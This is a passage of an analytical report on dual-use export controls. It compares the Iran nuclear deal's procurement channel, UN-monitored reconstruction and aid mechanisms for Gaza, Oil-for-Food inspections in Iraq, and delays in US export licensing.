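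A company had to apply to its national authority under its own country's law, and its government then submitted a proposal to the Council. The Council sent the proposal to the Joint Commission, the body of governments that oversaw the deal, and the commission's Procurement Working Group reviewed it. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran each had a vote in the group. An EU official coordinated the work without voting. The JCPOA's *Annex IV* sets out most of the time limits below, and the Joint Commission (2016) added working rules.

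| Step | Time allowed | What happens when the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The national authority reviews the exporter's application | Set by national law, if at all | The channel has no rule |
| The coordinator forwards the proposal to the working group | 1 working day | The channel has no rule |
| Each participant approves or rejects it | 20 working days, or 30 if any participant asks for more time | After 30 days without a rejection, the group recommends approval |
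| Two participants ask the Joint Commission to review a rejected proposal | 5 working days | The rejection stands |
| The Joint Commission decides by consensus | 10 working days | Without consensus, the rejection stands |
| The Security Council considers the recommendation | 5 working days | The recommendation takes effect |

An exporter whose proposal was referred to the Joint Commission still needed the objecting government to change its mind. The same governments sat on the commission, which decided by consensus.

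At the last step, the Council could reject a recommendation only by adopting a resolution, which any of its five permanent members could veto. So a single government could no longer stop a sale once the working group had recommended it.

The recommendation had to reach the Council within 35 working days, or 45 if the Joint Commission had reviewed the proposal. With the Council's five days, the longest route took 50 working days, or about ten weeks. That doesn't include the exporter's dealings with its own government or the translation, which the UN Secretariat completed before the review began, according to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017).

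An incomplete proposal would probably fail, though a government could resubmit it under the same reference number. A proposal could cover several goods, but the group decided on it as a whole, so one doubtful item could block the rest. Holds on Iraq's contracts had caused the same problem until the Security Council let suppliers split their contracts.

### Certificates and the right to look

Every proposal needed an end-use certificate, a signed statement of what the buyer would do with the goods and where. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran signed the certificates for nuclear uses, and the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade signed those for civilian uses. The certificate had to give the place where the goods would actually be used, so if a company's purchasing office was in one city and its factory in another, it had to list the factory.

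In the Joint Commission's model certificate, the buyer promised not to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or for any purpose it hadn't declared. The Iranian authority made the same promise on behalf of the state, and also promised not to pass the goods to anyone else in Iran without the exporting state's consent.

Iran had to let the exporting state check how dual-use goods were used, while the IAEA had access to the places where Iran planned to use goods on the nuclear list. Resolution 2231 required the exporting state to have a right to verify the end use and to be "in a position to exercise effectively" that right, but did not require it to carry out any checks. The state and Iran agreed on how any inspection would work, and the Joint Commission could provide experts.

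This left the decision to inspect with the government whose company had made the sale. In *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (2016), Albright and Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research organisation, doubted that many governments would send anyone. In a version updated to June 2017, they noted that nobody had reported an end-use check in Iran. They wanted any member of the working group to be able to inspect dual-use goods, and the United States to adopt a presumption of denial unless rigorous checks took place and the buyer had no military links.

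### How much the channel handled

The channel opened in January 2016 and had received 18 proposals by July 2017, according to the United Nations (2017). The Council had approved 12 and refused none, three were pending, and the governments concerned had withdrawn the other three.

Albright and Stricker had details of the first 16 applications, which four countries had submitted. About two thirds came from Germany. The goods included machine tools, carbon fibre, capacitors, frequency changers and a coordinate measuring machine. Six applications were for Iran's car industry, two for its oil and gas industry and one for its nuclear industry. Iran had used car, oil and dental companies as fronts for illegal purchases before, so a civilian buyer wasn't much reassurance by itself.

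The working group then became busier, reviewing ten proposals in one reporting period of 2017 (United Nations, 2017) and 13 in one period of 2018 (United Nations, 2018). Of those 13, it recommended eight for approval, two were withdrawn, and three were still under review. The reports come out every six months and carry pending cases forward, so adding up their totals would count some proposals twice. But the eight recommendations came after the July 2017 count, which suggests at least 20 approvals by the end of the 2018 period.

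The absence of refusals in these counts is a little misleading. Kazakhstan considered submitting a proposal to sell Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium, but members of the working group advised against it because they wouldn't approve the sale. This was effectively a refusal, but the counts don't include it. Some of the withdrawals may have had similar causes.

The United Nations (2022) reported that no new proposal had been submitted and approved since 24 June of that year. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, the Joint Commission reported that the working group had met five times in about six months, bringing its total to 99 meetings, and had no proposals to review. The letter does not give the total number of proposals over the channel's lifetime.

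UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. Under paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231, their return ended the provisions the channel was based on. The channel would have expired the following month anyway, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

The resolution did not preserve the channel, but paragraph 24 kept the main exemptions from it. Work on the Arak reactor and on making stable isotopes at the Fordow enrichment plant could continue under the terms of the deal, with ten days' notice. The committee that had overseen the older sanctions could also approve some transfers in advance, case by case.

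### Why so few governments used it

Unfamiliarity with the process seems to explain the slow start better than long approval times do. In June 2017, the UN official responsible for the resolution was still describing practical guidance and outreach as a priority. Ten weeks, plus the time spent with a national authority, is a long wait for a manufacturer with competitors. But the time limits can hardly have been the main obstacle, because the number of proposals rose from six in the first year to ten in the first five months of 2017 under the same limits.

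Albright and Stricker thought the review was too fast. Officials told them that an agency in one of the reviewing governments typically had one to five days to look at a proposal. That was little time to find out whether an Iranian importer had links to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces with wide business interests.

Fear of American sanctions better explains why the working group went from reviewing 13 proposals in one reporting period of 2018 to having none years later. The United States stopped taking part in the group on 9 May 2018 and later restored its own sanctions on Iran. A European firm could then have the Security Council's approval for a sale and still face American penalties for making it.

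The evidence for this is mostly timing, which doesn't show what individual exporters were thinking. The remaining governments seem to have recognised the difficulty. From January 2019 they discussed practical ways to keep the channel working, and they called on all states not to undermine the deal.

The third explanation is that Iran bought what it wanted elsewhere. German state intelligence reported that throughout 2016 Iran tried to obtain goods for long-range missiles, and Albright and Stricker concluded that illicit buying was Iran's more common route to military goods. This shows that Iran was willing to evade controls, but it does little to explain why a car factory's machine tool didn't go through the channel. Albright and Stricker also knew of two cases in which Iran's atomic energy organisation had asked foreign suppliers directly for sensitive nuclear-related goods. A government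 detected both requests and made clear that it intended to refuse the exports.

Some purchases could legally be made outside the channel. Fuel and equipment for light-water reactors, such as the one at Bushehr, needed only a notification, as did the work at Arak and Fordow. Russia had sent six notifications about light-water reactors by mid-2017, and the Council received eight notifications in the second half of 2022, when no proposals were approved. So some nuclear trade with Iran continued after the trade that needed approval had stopped.

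Testing any of these explanations properly would require knowing how much Iran would have bought if approval had been easy. There may have been few proposals partly because Iran's demand for the listed goods was modest.

### Goods that never entered the channel

The working group could review only what governments sent it. Each government decided for itself whether a product met the description on a list, and whether an unlisted product could contribute to forbidden activities. If a government decided that a sale did not have to go through the channel, no outside body checked that decision.

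Critics objected that this left the most important judgement to the party with an interest in the sale. Albright and Stricker also worried about incompetence. Many countries enforced export controls poorly or effectively had none, and officials there might not recognise a dual-use item. They also doubted that Russia and China would report every sale that needed only a notification. Their evidence is indirect and consists largely of the governments' behaviour under earlier sanctions.

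A government could ask the working group whether a proposal fell within the channel, and the group would try to answer within nine working days. But the group could answer only by consensus, and governments didn't have to ask.

An outside check on classification would expose commercial secrets. To confirm that a pump was below a threshold, the reviewers would need its specifications and the buyer's name, and they would include Iran and the governments of rival manufacturers. The participants had already accepted this risk for the goods they did review. The Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* commits them to prevent unauthorised disclosure of proposals, including by physical security. The same precautions could have protected a check on classification.

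The stronger reply concerns sovereignty. Governments license exports under their own laws, and few would let a committee of other states review the sales they had decided not to refer. A government might also fear that rivals would use such a check to delay ordinary trade. Yet the states had already accepted a binding Council decision on listed goods. Each state still had much control over how far that decision bound it, because it kept the power to decide what counted as listed.

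### Blocking, reasons and silence

The two procedures look similar on paper, with short deadlines and a route upwards for disputes. They gave an objector very different powers.

| | United States | Iran channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a sale alone | The chair of the Operating Committee, if no department appeals, and ultimately the President | Any participant in the working group |
| Who must give reasons | A department that recommends denial, and BIS when it notifies the applicant | A participant that objects "should" give relevant information, as appropriate |
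| A reviewer stays silent | After 30 days, it has no objection | After 30 working days, it has no objection |
| The deciding body stays silent | The application keeps waiting | The Security Council's silence puts the recommendation into effect |

An American department that objects without good reasons will probably lose, because it has to cite the law and other officials can outvote it on appeal. A government in the Iran channel could withhold most of its reasons, and nobody could outvote it. It was in a similar position to a member of the 661 Committee on Iraq, except that it had to object within 30 working days and couldn't leave a sale on hold indefinitely.

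When silence counts as consent, an idle reviewer can't hold up a sale. But a reviewer who still has doubts at the deadline must either approve or object. Some American officials in this position recommended denials they might not have otherwise. Albright and Stricker similarly urged Western governments to reject any proposal in the Iran channel that they hadn't had time to investigate, and to let the exporting state resubmit it.

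An objection set the exporter back further in the Iran channel than it does in Washington, where it starts a dispute with its own deadlines. In the Iran channel, an objection usually ended the proposal, and the exporting government had to start again with a new review of up to 30 working days.

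## Independent monitoring of approved goods

The Iran channel left inspections to the exporting governments, but the UN employed monitors in Gaza and Iraq. The monitors in Gaza followed building materials to where people used them, and those in Iraq confirmed at the border that goods had arrived.

A monitor compares what the authority approved with what was delivered and used. Suppose a builder has approval to use 100 tonnes of cement in a clinic. The monitor can check that 100 tonnes crossed the border and that a dealer sold the same amount to this builder. It can then measure the finished walls and floors and estimate how much cement went into them. If the estimate is 70 tonnes, the builder has to account for the other 30.

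Some monitors can only write a report, while others can stop the next delivery or hold back payment. It also matters who appoints and pays them, because an inspector who needs the builder's goodwill for the next job has a reason to report that all the goods are accounted for. The UN chose the monitors in both Gaza and Iraq. International donors paid for the monitoring in Gaza, while in Iraq the UN paid private firms under contract.

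### The Gaza Reconstruction Mechanism

Israel tightened its restrictions on goods entering Gaza after Hamas took control there in 2007. From 2010 it let in most goods except those it considered dual-use, but its dual-use list for Gaza was long. According to Oxfam's *Treading Water* (2017), a study of how the controls affected water projects, the list came to include bricks, asphalt and wood panels more than 2 centimetres thick, and Israel added smoke detectors and castor oil in November 2015.

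The UN brokered the Gaza Reconstruction Mechanism in September 2014 so that builders could get dual-use building materials and Israel could be confident about where they went. Robert Serry, then the UN's envoy, said UN monitoring would provide assurance that nobody diverted the materials from civilian use. His office described the mechanism as an agreement between Israel and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, with the UN as broker, but the text names the UN as a third party. That makes the UN partly responsible for how well the mechanism works, which could make the UN less willing to report problems with it.

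The mechanism had three tracks for homes: repairing damage from the 2014 war, building or rebuilding other homes, and finishing houses started before the war. A fourth track, the Project Stream, covered large construction and infrastructure projects, including waterworks. On this track, Israel first approved the project and then decided separately on each dual-use item, so it could refuse the pumps for a pumping station it had already approved.

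| Step | Who acts | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors and contractors join | The Palestinian Authority vets them and the UN inspects them | Rejection by the Palestinian Authority or Israel |
| A project enters the system | The Palestinian Authority forwards the plans, the exact location and the quantities of each material | Rejection by Israel |
| Each dual-use item comes up for approval | The Palestinian Authority forwards the specifications | Rejection by Israel |
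| The goods cross into Gaza | Israeli officials inspect them at the Kerem Shalom crossing | Failure to pass the inspection, or lack of time to finish it |
| Builders use the goods | The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) monitors their use | Suspension of the vendor or contractor |

The Israeli decisions came from COGAT, the unit of Israel's Defence Ministry that carries out government policy in the West Bank and Gaza.

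Buyers could get the materials only from approved vendors. By early 2017, 72 of the 255 vendors were under suspension. Most suspensions of vendors and contractors followed monitoring reports, but in a minority of cases Israel acted alone, citing security. Those suspended had no right of appeal. The reports weren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much cement was diverted. The UN's monitors may have caught a lot of diversion, or they may have penalised vendors for poor record-keeping.

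### From application to finished reservoir

Airstrikes in 2014 destroyed the Al Muntar reservoir, Gaza City's main water store. The city needed the reservoir to hold water bought from Israel's national water company and to extend that supply by mixing it with salty groundwater. KfW, a German state development bank, agreed to finance the rebuilding at an estimated cost of $820,000.

The project entered the mechanism's online system in July 2015. COGAT took up to 153 days to respond on most of the dual-use items. It refused some and approved others in smaller quantities than the design required, so the engineers had to change their plans. The project engineer blamed the delay on these changes and on the unclear process. Direct, informal contact between KfW and COGAT partly made up for these problems. The reservoir was ready in November 2016, sixteen months after the application.

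UN monitors could do little to speed up approval because they checked how builders used materials, which they could do only after the materials arrived. Clean reports from a builder's earlier sites could have helped if COGAT had treated them as a reason to trust that builder with the next order. Applicants tried to create precedents themselves by copying the exact description of an approved item into their next application.

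Goods for a second water project needed approval from two places. In January 2016 the EU approved funding for two tanks to improve the water supply of some 50,000 people in Khan Yunis, in southern Gaza. The contractor was due to finish a year later. The tanks needed 116 dual-use items, and approval for all of them took about 18 months, according to *Improvements to the mechanism for the import of restricted items to Gaza*, an account by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

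Israel also required clearance for 33 items, including chemicals and telecommunications equipment, through a separate channel, even though the UN had agreed to monitor them. OCHA considered this channel less accountable than the UN-brokered one. The last clearances came in January 2018, and the expected completion date slipped to the second quarter of 2019.

### Homes and waterworks

The mechanism worked much better for houses than for water systems. The 2014 war destroyed or severely damaged the homes of nearly 100,000 people, displacing them. OCHA reported, using figures from aid agencies working on shelter, that more than 85 per cent of those homes had been rebuilt by the end of 2018.

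Oxfam used UNOPS data for November 2016 on water, sanitation and hygiene projects. By then, applicants had submitted 5,373 dual-use items, of which 856, or 16 per cent, had entered Gaza. Another 2,950 were still awaiting approval. Only 64 of the 142 projects in the system were complete.

Some of the items outside the 16 per cent belonged to projects that had applied only recently, and others had approval but hadn't yet arrived, so Israel had not refused all of them. The figure also counts a valve and a large pump as one item each.

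Waiting times are better evidence of delay. Oxfam charted them for 1,981 pending items, a smaller group than the 2,950. Of these, 979 had waited more than 100 days, including 679 that had waited more than 200. The chart shows only 475 items waiting between 61 and 100 days, although Oxfam wrote that most were in that range. All the items were still pending, so their final waits would have been longer.

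Much of the difference probably comes from how many different items reviewers had to consider. A house needs large amounts of a few standard materials, such as cement, gravel and steel bars, while a water plant needs many different components, each of which had to be reviewed. OCHA also found that imports of dual-use items other than building materials had been harder and less predictable.

Nobody knows how quickly Gaza would have recovered without the mechanism. Oxfam, a severe critic, accepted that the mechanism had let in materials on a scale that might otherwise have been impossible, and that most repairs to water systems damaged in 2014 were complete. A lack of money and poor coordination between the Palestinian authorities in Gaza and the West Bank also held up projects.

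Compliance was expensive. Donor agencies hired extra staff to deal with the mechanism, and many projects included contingency budgets for their contractors. Local charities often couldn't afford this, and their grants could run out before the items arrived. None of these charities used the Project Stream directly for water projects.

The controls also encouraged illegal resale. According to AURDIP's summary of its findings, *Answers to 10 FAQs on Israel's dual-use policy* (2022), the Israeli human rights organisation Gisha reported in January 2022 that delays and suspensions under the mechanism reinforced a black market. Scarcity makes resale likely, because a family that has an allocation of cement but can't afford a builder can sell the cement to a neighbour who has money but no allocation. The sale is diversion even if the neighbour uses the cement to build a kitchen. A monitor who finds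 the cement missing from the first house may be unable to tell whether it went into a kitchen or a tunnel.

### Who was right about the delays

Israel's case for keeping the final decision rests on the harm a mistake could do. Hamas had built tunnels with concrete, and armed groups had fired rockets from Gaza. Israeli authorities said that opening the crossings would significantly undermine the security of Israelis. If the UN reports that cement has disappeared, the vendor may be suspended, but that doesn't recover the cement. Israelis were most at risk from such a failure, so their government understandably didn't want to hand the decision to somebody else.

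Some Israeli security figures disagreed with the policy, including Natti Sharoni, a retired major general, who said that closing off Gaza caused political damage and didn't help stop weapons smuggling. Oxfam also noted that Israel had described its restrictions as part of "economic warfare" against Hamas. Good evidence from monitoring about where cement goes should lead to faster approval if the aim is to prevent diversion, but it gives Israel no reason to approve anything if the aim is to put economic pressure on Hamas.

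The UN defended its involvement by saying that Israel and the Palestinian Authority had asked for its help, and that it continued to call for an end to the blockade while it helped. According to a United Nations transcript, UNOPS later told UN member states that its monitoring mechanisms in Gaza and Yemen built the confidence that allows goods to move.

Oxfam's main charge was that Israel kept the same power to delay or refuse goods, even though other countries now paid for strict monitoring of how the goods were used. Applicants said the item-by-item review worked just as it had when they dealt directly with Israeli officials before 2014. This is good evidence that the procedure hadn't changed, but Oxfam didn't compare approval times before and after. Monitoring probably helped cement reach homes. It seems to have helped much less with pumps and electronics, where Israel still examined every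 item.

The parties agreed in February 2018 to review the mechanism and introduced changes in January 2019. Israel promised to process every dual-use item within 45 working days. More contractors could take part, donors got more access to monitor their own projects, and a new UN unit in Gaza would find and try to clear blockages. OCHA expected these changes to help significantly, but it was writing soon after they began and mentioned no consequence for missing the 45-day limit. Three years later, Gisha was still describing delays and a lack of transparency.

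### Tracking aid under the UN 2720 mechanism

After war began in October 2023, Security Council resolution 2720, adopted that December, called for a new UN mechanism to speed up relief for Gaza. UNOPS runs it. Aid organisations submit a request for each consignment, UN staff check the paperwork, and COGAT decides. UN monitors then track the goods. During negotiations to include Egypt, a United Nations statement said UNOPS hoped to cover every supply route in one database that would follow cargo up to the point of delivery.

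UN2720 Mechanism's *June 2025 Monthly Overview* (2025) gives these approval times:

| Time from request to approval | Share of approvals |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days | 35% |
| 11 to 19 days | 19% |
| 20 to 30 days | 15% |
| More than 30 days | 31% |

The count includes time when COGAT sends a request back for clarification, so it measures the applicant's actual wait, unlike the American 90-day limit, which leaves such time out. But the count covers only approved requests. A request that has waited six months doesn't affect the figures until it is approved, and 520 of the 2,438 requests received by the end of June 2025 were still in process.

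Requests involving dual-use goods fared worse. The mechanism had recorded 389 requests involving "critical humanitarian items", its term for goods that Israel considers dual-use. COGAT had cleared 121 and rejected 53, and the other 215 were still under review.

The monitors also recorded what happened after approval. Of 1,090 lorryloads collected from the crossings in June 2025, 47 reached their intended destination inside Gaza. Hungry people or armed groups took the other 1,043 on the way. The UN2720 Mechanism reported both kinds of interception as a single figure. The split matters to an aid agency, because a crowd taking flour to eat is very different from an armed group taking it to sell, and it matters even more to a government worried about diversion.

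The UN2720 Mechanism (2025) reports that over 8,200 tonnes of aid reached their intended destination in September, more than in the previous three months combined. Yet the approved aid still waiting to enter Gaza grew from about 105,000 tonnes at the end of June to 182,000 at the end of September, and faster approval would have done little for the people waiting for it.

Disputes over what could enter Gaza continued after the October 2025 ceasefire. By early November Israel had rejected more than 100 aid requests, according to Global Issues' *Israel has rejected over 100 aid requests since Gaza ceasefire, UN says* (2025). It rejected more than half because it hadn't authorised the organisation to bring in relief, not because of the goods. Israel refused some items, such as solar panels, generators and vehicle parts, because it considered them dual-use or outside the scope of humanitarian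 aid. In December the EU complained that Israel was turning back too many lorries carrying shelters, tents and sleeping bags, according to The National's *EU criticises Israeli dual use restrictions delaying aid for Gaza* (2025).

For years, applicants have had trouble predicting such refusals. Oxfam found in 2017 that they had no general guidance on which items would be acceptable, and Gisha called the Israeli list vague and opaque in 2022. Suppliers to Iraq could at least read the entries in the Goods Review List. A monitor can't remove this uncertainty, because it checks goods against an approval and has no say in what gets approved.

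The restrictions continued into 2026. Bernama (2026) reported that in one week of February, fewer than 60 per cent of consignments from Egypt could be unloaded at Kerem Shalom. The UN's relief chief told the Security Council that slow approvals, customs procedures and dual-use restrictions were still keeping out critical supplies (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question*). Israel reopened the Zikim crossing in mid-April, but a later United Nations briefing still described dual-use restrictions as a heavy constraint.

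### Inspectors at Iraq's border

Private firms inspected goods entering Iraq under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. Lloyd's Register Inspection, a British firm, did this from the programme's start until February 1999, when Cotecna, a Swiss company, took over until the programme ended in 2003. The inspectors compared each cargo with its shipping papers and with the approval from the UN's sanctions committee. They could count, weigh or visually inspect the goods, take samples and order laboratory tests. The UN paid the supplier from Iraq's oil account only after the inspectors confirmed that the goods had arrived and matched the documents.

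A supplier therefore had a strong reason to deliver what the contract described. But the inspectors dealt only with goods bought through the programme. They had no mandate to stop or report smuggling, even when they saw it. Several later told investigators how frustrating this was.

The investigators worked for the Independent Inquiry Committee, which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in 2004 under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. According to the committee's 2005 report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme*, they conducted more than 1,100 interviews and collected over twelve million pages of documents.

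The final report of Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), found no systematic failure by Lloyd's or Cotecna to do what their contracts required. This does not fully clear the two companies, because the committee did not have the time or resources for a full review and concentrated on allegations of serious wrongdoing.

The committee found corruption at Saybolt, the Dutch company that inspected Iraq's oil exports. In 2001 a Saybolt inspector took a bribe to let a tanker load more oil than the UN had approved. This happened twice before the tanker's captain alerted the authorities. Saybolt's managing director had also recommended one of the company's private clients to Iraq's oil minister as a buyer. The committee had no evidence that he profited from this or let it affect inspections, but considered him to have put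 himself in Iraq's debt.

Cotecna employed the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. In PBS's *Oil for Food Report Released*, Volcker explained that the son was at least marginally involved in helping the company win its UN contract. The committee did not conclude that the Secretary-General knew about this.

### How a false price passes inspection

Iraq could carry out its main import fraud without bribing inspectors. From mid-1999 it made suppliers pay for transport inside the country, often at far more than the real cost. From 2000 it generally demanded a further ten per cent of the contract value, which it called a fee for after-sales service. Suppliers raised their prices to cover these payments and recovered the money from the UN account.

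Suppose a pump costs $1 million. The supplier writes a contract for $1.1 million and secretly sends the extra $100,000 to a bank account that Iraq controls. The pump that arrives is the right model and works perfectly. The inspector correctly confirms that it matches the approved contract, and the UN pays $1.1 million. The inspection doesn't reveal the kickback because the false statement is the price in the contract itself.

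In one case, Maloney Industries, a Canadian firm, sold Iraq equipment for testing oil wells. The contract price was about 2.15 million German marks, plus ten per cent for "supervision, testing & commissioning". When UN officials asked about the extra charge, Maloney first said that two of its staff would work for a total of 17 days. When they asked for a breakdown, it raised this to 41 days and sent a list of costs that came to almost exactly the amount in the contract.

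In January 2003, before the equipment reached Iraq, a consultant who had signed the contract for Maloney sent €109,688 to an Iraqi-controlled account in Jordan. The amount matched the charge for the service. The inquiry found no evidence that Maloney had financed the payment or known about it.

The UN was to pay the service charge only after Cotecna confirmed the work, and it never paid because the invasion began before any work took place. Tying payment to inspection protected the UN's money in this case, but it didn't stop Iraq from receiving its kickback, which investigators later discovered from bank records.

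The Independent Inquiry Committee linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods under the UN Oil-for-Food Programme, although some of those companies may not have known. The kickbacks came to more than $1.5 billion, and illegal surcharges on oil brought Iraq's illicit income from the programme to about $1.8 billion. Oil smuggling outside the programme was worth an estimated $10.99 billion, according to ReliefWeb.

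Comparing prices can reveal this kind of fraud without bank records. The committee compared more than 1,600 contracts with market data and found that Iraq had paid well above the market price, with the gap growing over time. American defence auditors had examined 759 contracts in 2003 and found possible overpricing in about half of them, totalling about $656 million on contracts worth $3.1 billion. Neither comparison proves kickbacks in a particular contract, because the risk of selling to Iraq and middlemen's fees could also raise prices. But a large gap would have been a good reason to ask a supplier for its accounts.

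Volcker credited the programme with helping to keep weapons of mass destruction out of Saddam Hussein's hands, in remarks reproduced by Global Policy Forum. Checking the type of goods was relevant to that aim, and the kickbacks don't show that inspection failed to keep out weapons. However, secret cash could pay for goods that no inspector checked.

### What makes a monitor independent and useful

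A monitor needs access that the people it is checking can't easily withdraw. The UN 2720 monitors follow aid inside Gaza only where they have permission to go, so their figures are least reliable in the places outsiders most want to know about. If a monitor can't reach a site, it should say so in its report, and the approver should treat the result as unknown.

A monitor also needs to collect its own data. UN auditors found cases in which Lloyd's hadn't independently verified bulk cargo or tested medicines and vaccines, so its inspectors were largely passing on somebody else's information. Some inspectors also complained of too few staff, poor equipment and too little independence from the UN office that managed the programme. Hiring a private company doesn't solve these problems if the client decides how much inspection to pay for.

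The right to report should cover more than the items on a form. An inspector in Iraq who saw smuggled goods go past had information that the Security Council needed, but reporting it wasn't part of the job. In Gaza, monitoring reports stayed private. Publishing every detail could expose trade secrets or help thieves, but the UN could have published the number and type of violations. Suspended vendors could have seen the evidence against them and responded to it.

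Even a good monitoring report achieves little if the approver can ignore it. In February 2001 the UN's oil overseers warned the 661 Committee that little-known intermediaries were buying Iraq's oil and reselling it to traders. Iraq kept collecting surcharges until the autumn of 2002. It stopped after committee members insisted on setting prices retroactively, which reduced demand for the oil.

In Gaza, an adverse report could lead to a vendor's suspension, but a good report didn't have to lead to any benefit. An agreement could have required Israel to decide within, say, ten working days on standard pipes for any contractor that had passed its last five inspections, while letting Israel keep its full review for chemicals and electronics. Contractors would then have had more reason to welcome inspectors, and the UN's monitoring would have directly affected delays. Israel would have needed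 to trust the UN's findings enough to give up some discretion over pipes, which the mechanism never required.

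## What delay and secrecy cost

Israel could leave a request for a water pump in Gaza unanswered for months without saying why. American exporters now make a similar complaint about BIS, and theirs is better documented because the agency, the exporters and members of Congress have all published figures on waiting times. The figures range from 38 days to more than a year, mostly because the sources count different things.

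### How long a licence takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal year 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 days for calendar year 2025, so nearly all of the official increase came before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, about 20 per cent fewer than in 2023.

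In a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted, Senator Elizabeth Warren called 62 days "a stark increase" on 2023 but left out the 2024 figure of 60 days. That figure is hard to check without the missing annual report for 2024, which Warren asked BIS for, and BIS's new leadership had a reason to show that its predecessors were slow too.

*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics, reports that licences to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from data that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body for American chip companies, collected from its members. A person familiar with BIS's work told Bloomberg that such exports need a licence only if the item has a use in missiles or the end user is on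 a US blacklist. If that's right, the average covers only a small group of difficult cases.

The longest average review times come from a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Between January and March 2026, 31 firms gave substantive answers. Of those that answered the question about review times, 56 per cent reported an average of more than 180 days, and a third reported between 300 and 390. Only 22 per cent reported an average within the 90-day limit.

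In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, Zheng reports a survey of 31 respondents that the US-China Business Council ran in July 2026. Two thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had licences pending for one to two years.

| Figure | Sample | Interest of the sponsor or source | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security: 62 days on average in 2025 | All applications processed that year | Wants to look prompt | Leaves out applications still pending |
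| SIA: 76 days on average in early 2025 | Members' chip exports to allies | Represents the applicants | Covers exports that may be unusually difficult |
| CSIS: 56% of firms average over 180 days | 31 firms, two thirds in semiconductors and nearly all large | A foundation grant paid for the work, but SIA and two other trade bodies sent out the survey | Firms with complaints were more likely to answer |
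| US-China Business Council: 66% of firms have waited three months or more | 31 respondents, fewer on some questions | Represents companies that want to sell to China | Counts a firm as delayed even if most of its licences are on time |

All of these figures could be accurate, because CSIS counted each firm once, however many applications it filed. If 14 per cent of all applications took 200 days and the rest took 40, the overall average would be about 62 days, but a firm that filed only slow applications would report 200. Many of the slow cases probably involve China. The 20 firms that named China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the other seven, a very small group.

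The Business Council's figure is even further from an average. A company that files 100 applications a year, each with a 3 per cent chance of taking more than three months, has a 95 per cent chance of at least one such delay. The survey is evidence that many exporters run into long delays, but it doesn't show what share of applications take that long.

### The applications an average leaves out

BIS's average, like the UN's approval times for aid to Gaza, leaves out applications that are still pending. Suppose BIS receives ten applications, decides nine in 30 days each and leaves the tenth pending. The average is 30 days, however long the tenth applicant has been waiting. If BIS then decides the tenth after 400 days, the average rises to 67. An agency that clears its oldest cases will therefore look slower for a while than if it had ignored them.

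Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives roughly how many applications are waiting. The average number pending equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each spends in the system.

- At 38,000 applications a year, about 104 arrive each day. If each takes 38 days, about 4,000 are pending at any time.
- With 20 per cent fewer, about 83 arrive each day. If each takes 62 days, about 5,200 are pending.

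So the number waiting would have grown by about 30 per cent even though BIS was handling a fifth fewer applications.

The calculation assumes that BIS decides applications as fast as they arrive and that every application eventually gets a decision, which is doubtful for 2025. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of processed licences fell by roughly 25 per cent that year, while the person familiar with BIS's work said applications fell by 15 per cent. If both figures are right, and BIS kept up with its applications in 2024, about 4,000 more applications arrived in 2025 than BIS decided. The estimate of 5,200 and the official average would then both be too low.

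That might help explain why the average rose by only two days in a year that included a 43-day government shutdown and, according to Bloomberg, a months-long pause in licensing. BIS could settle the question by publishing how many applications are pending. Warren asked for the numbers received and processed, and set a deadline of 12 August 2026.

### What exporters lose

In the CSIS survey, 54 per cent of firms said they had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays. Among those that put a value on their delayed exports, 76 per cent put it above $10 million and 24 per cent above $50 million. One firm reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS called an extreme outlier that it couldn't verify. Some of the delayed sales will go ahead later, so not all of this value is lost.

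Delays cost firms money even when the sale goes ahead. About 42 per cent of firms reported the cost of holding stock, and 12 per cent had paid penalties for late delivery. Customers also started looking for suppliers that didn't need an American licence, and 62 per cent of firms said the delays had damaged existing relationships.

Sean Stein, head of the US-China Business Council, claimed that its members had lost billions of dollars of business, according to *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News/NPR, 2026). The evidence for that total is thin. In the Council's survey, 36 per cent of companies reported losses of at least tens of millions of dollars, and 73 per cent had lost sales to Chinese competitors. The percentages in that part of the survey all fit a base of 11 or 22 companies, and if there were 11, then 73 per cent is eight companies.

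A sale lost to a licensing delay is always a cost to the seller, but whether it is also a loss to the United States depends on what BIS would have decided. If BIS would have approved the sale, the delay prevented it without any benefit. Otherwise the sale would have been lost anyway, and a faster answer would only have shortened the firm's wait.

Delay also doesn't keep a technology from a buyer who can get the same thing elsewhere. In the CSIS survey, 88 per cent of firms said foreign competitors made comparable products. In the Business Council's survey, 82 per cent of companies said their pending licences were for items with comparable foreign alternatives. Exporters have an obvious reason to say this, and neither survey checked whether it was true. In April 2026, a House committee unanimously passed a bill on reviewing the competitive market for certain technology when officials consider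 a licence.

Respondents who knew about licensing in other countries told CSIS that most American allies finished their reviews within 60 days. BIS's official average is almost the same, so the claim that American licensing is unusually slow depends on the cases that take much longer.

### Staff, difficult cases and policy holds

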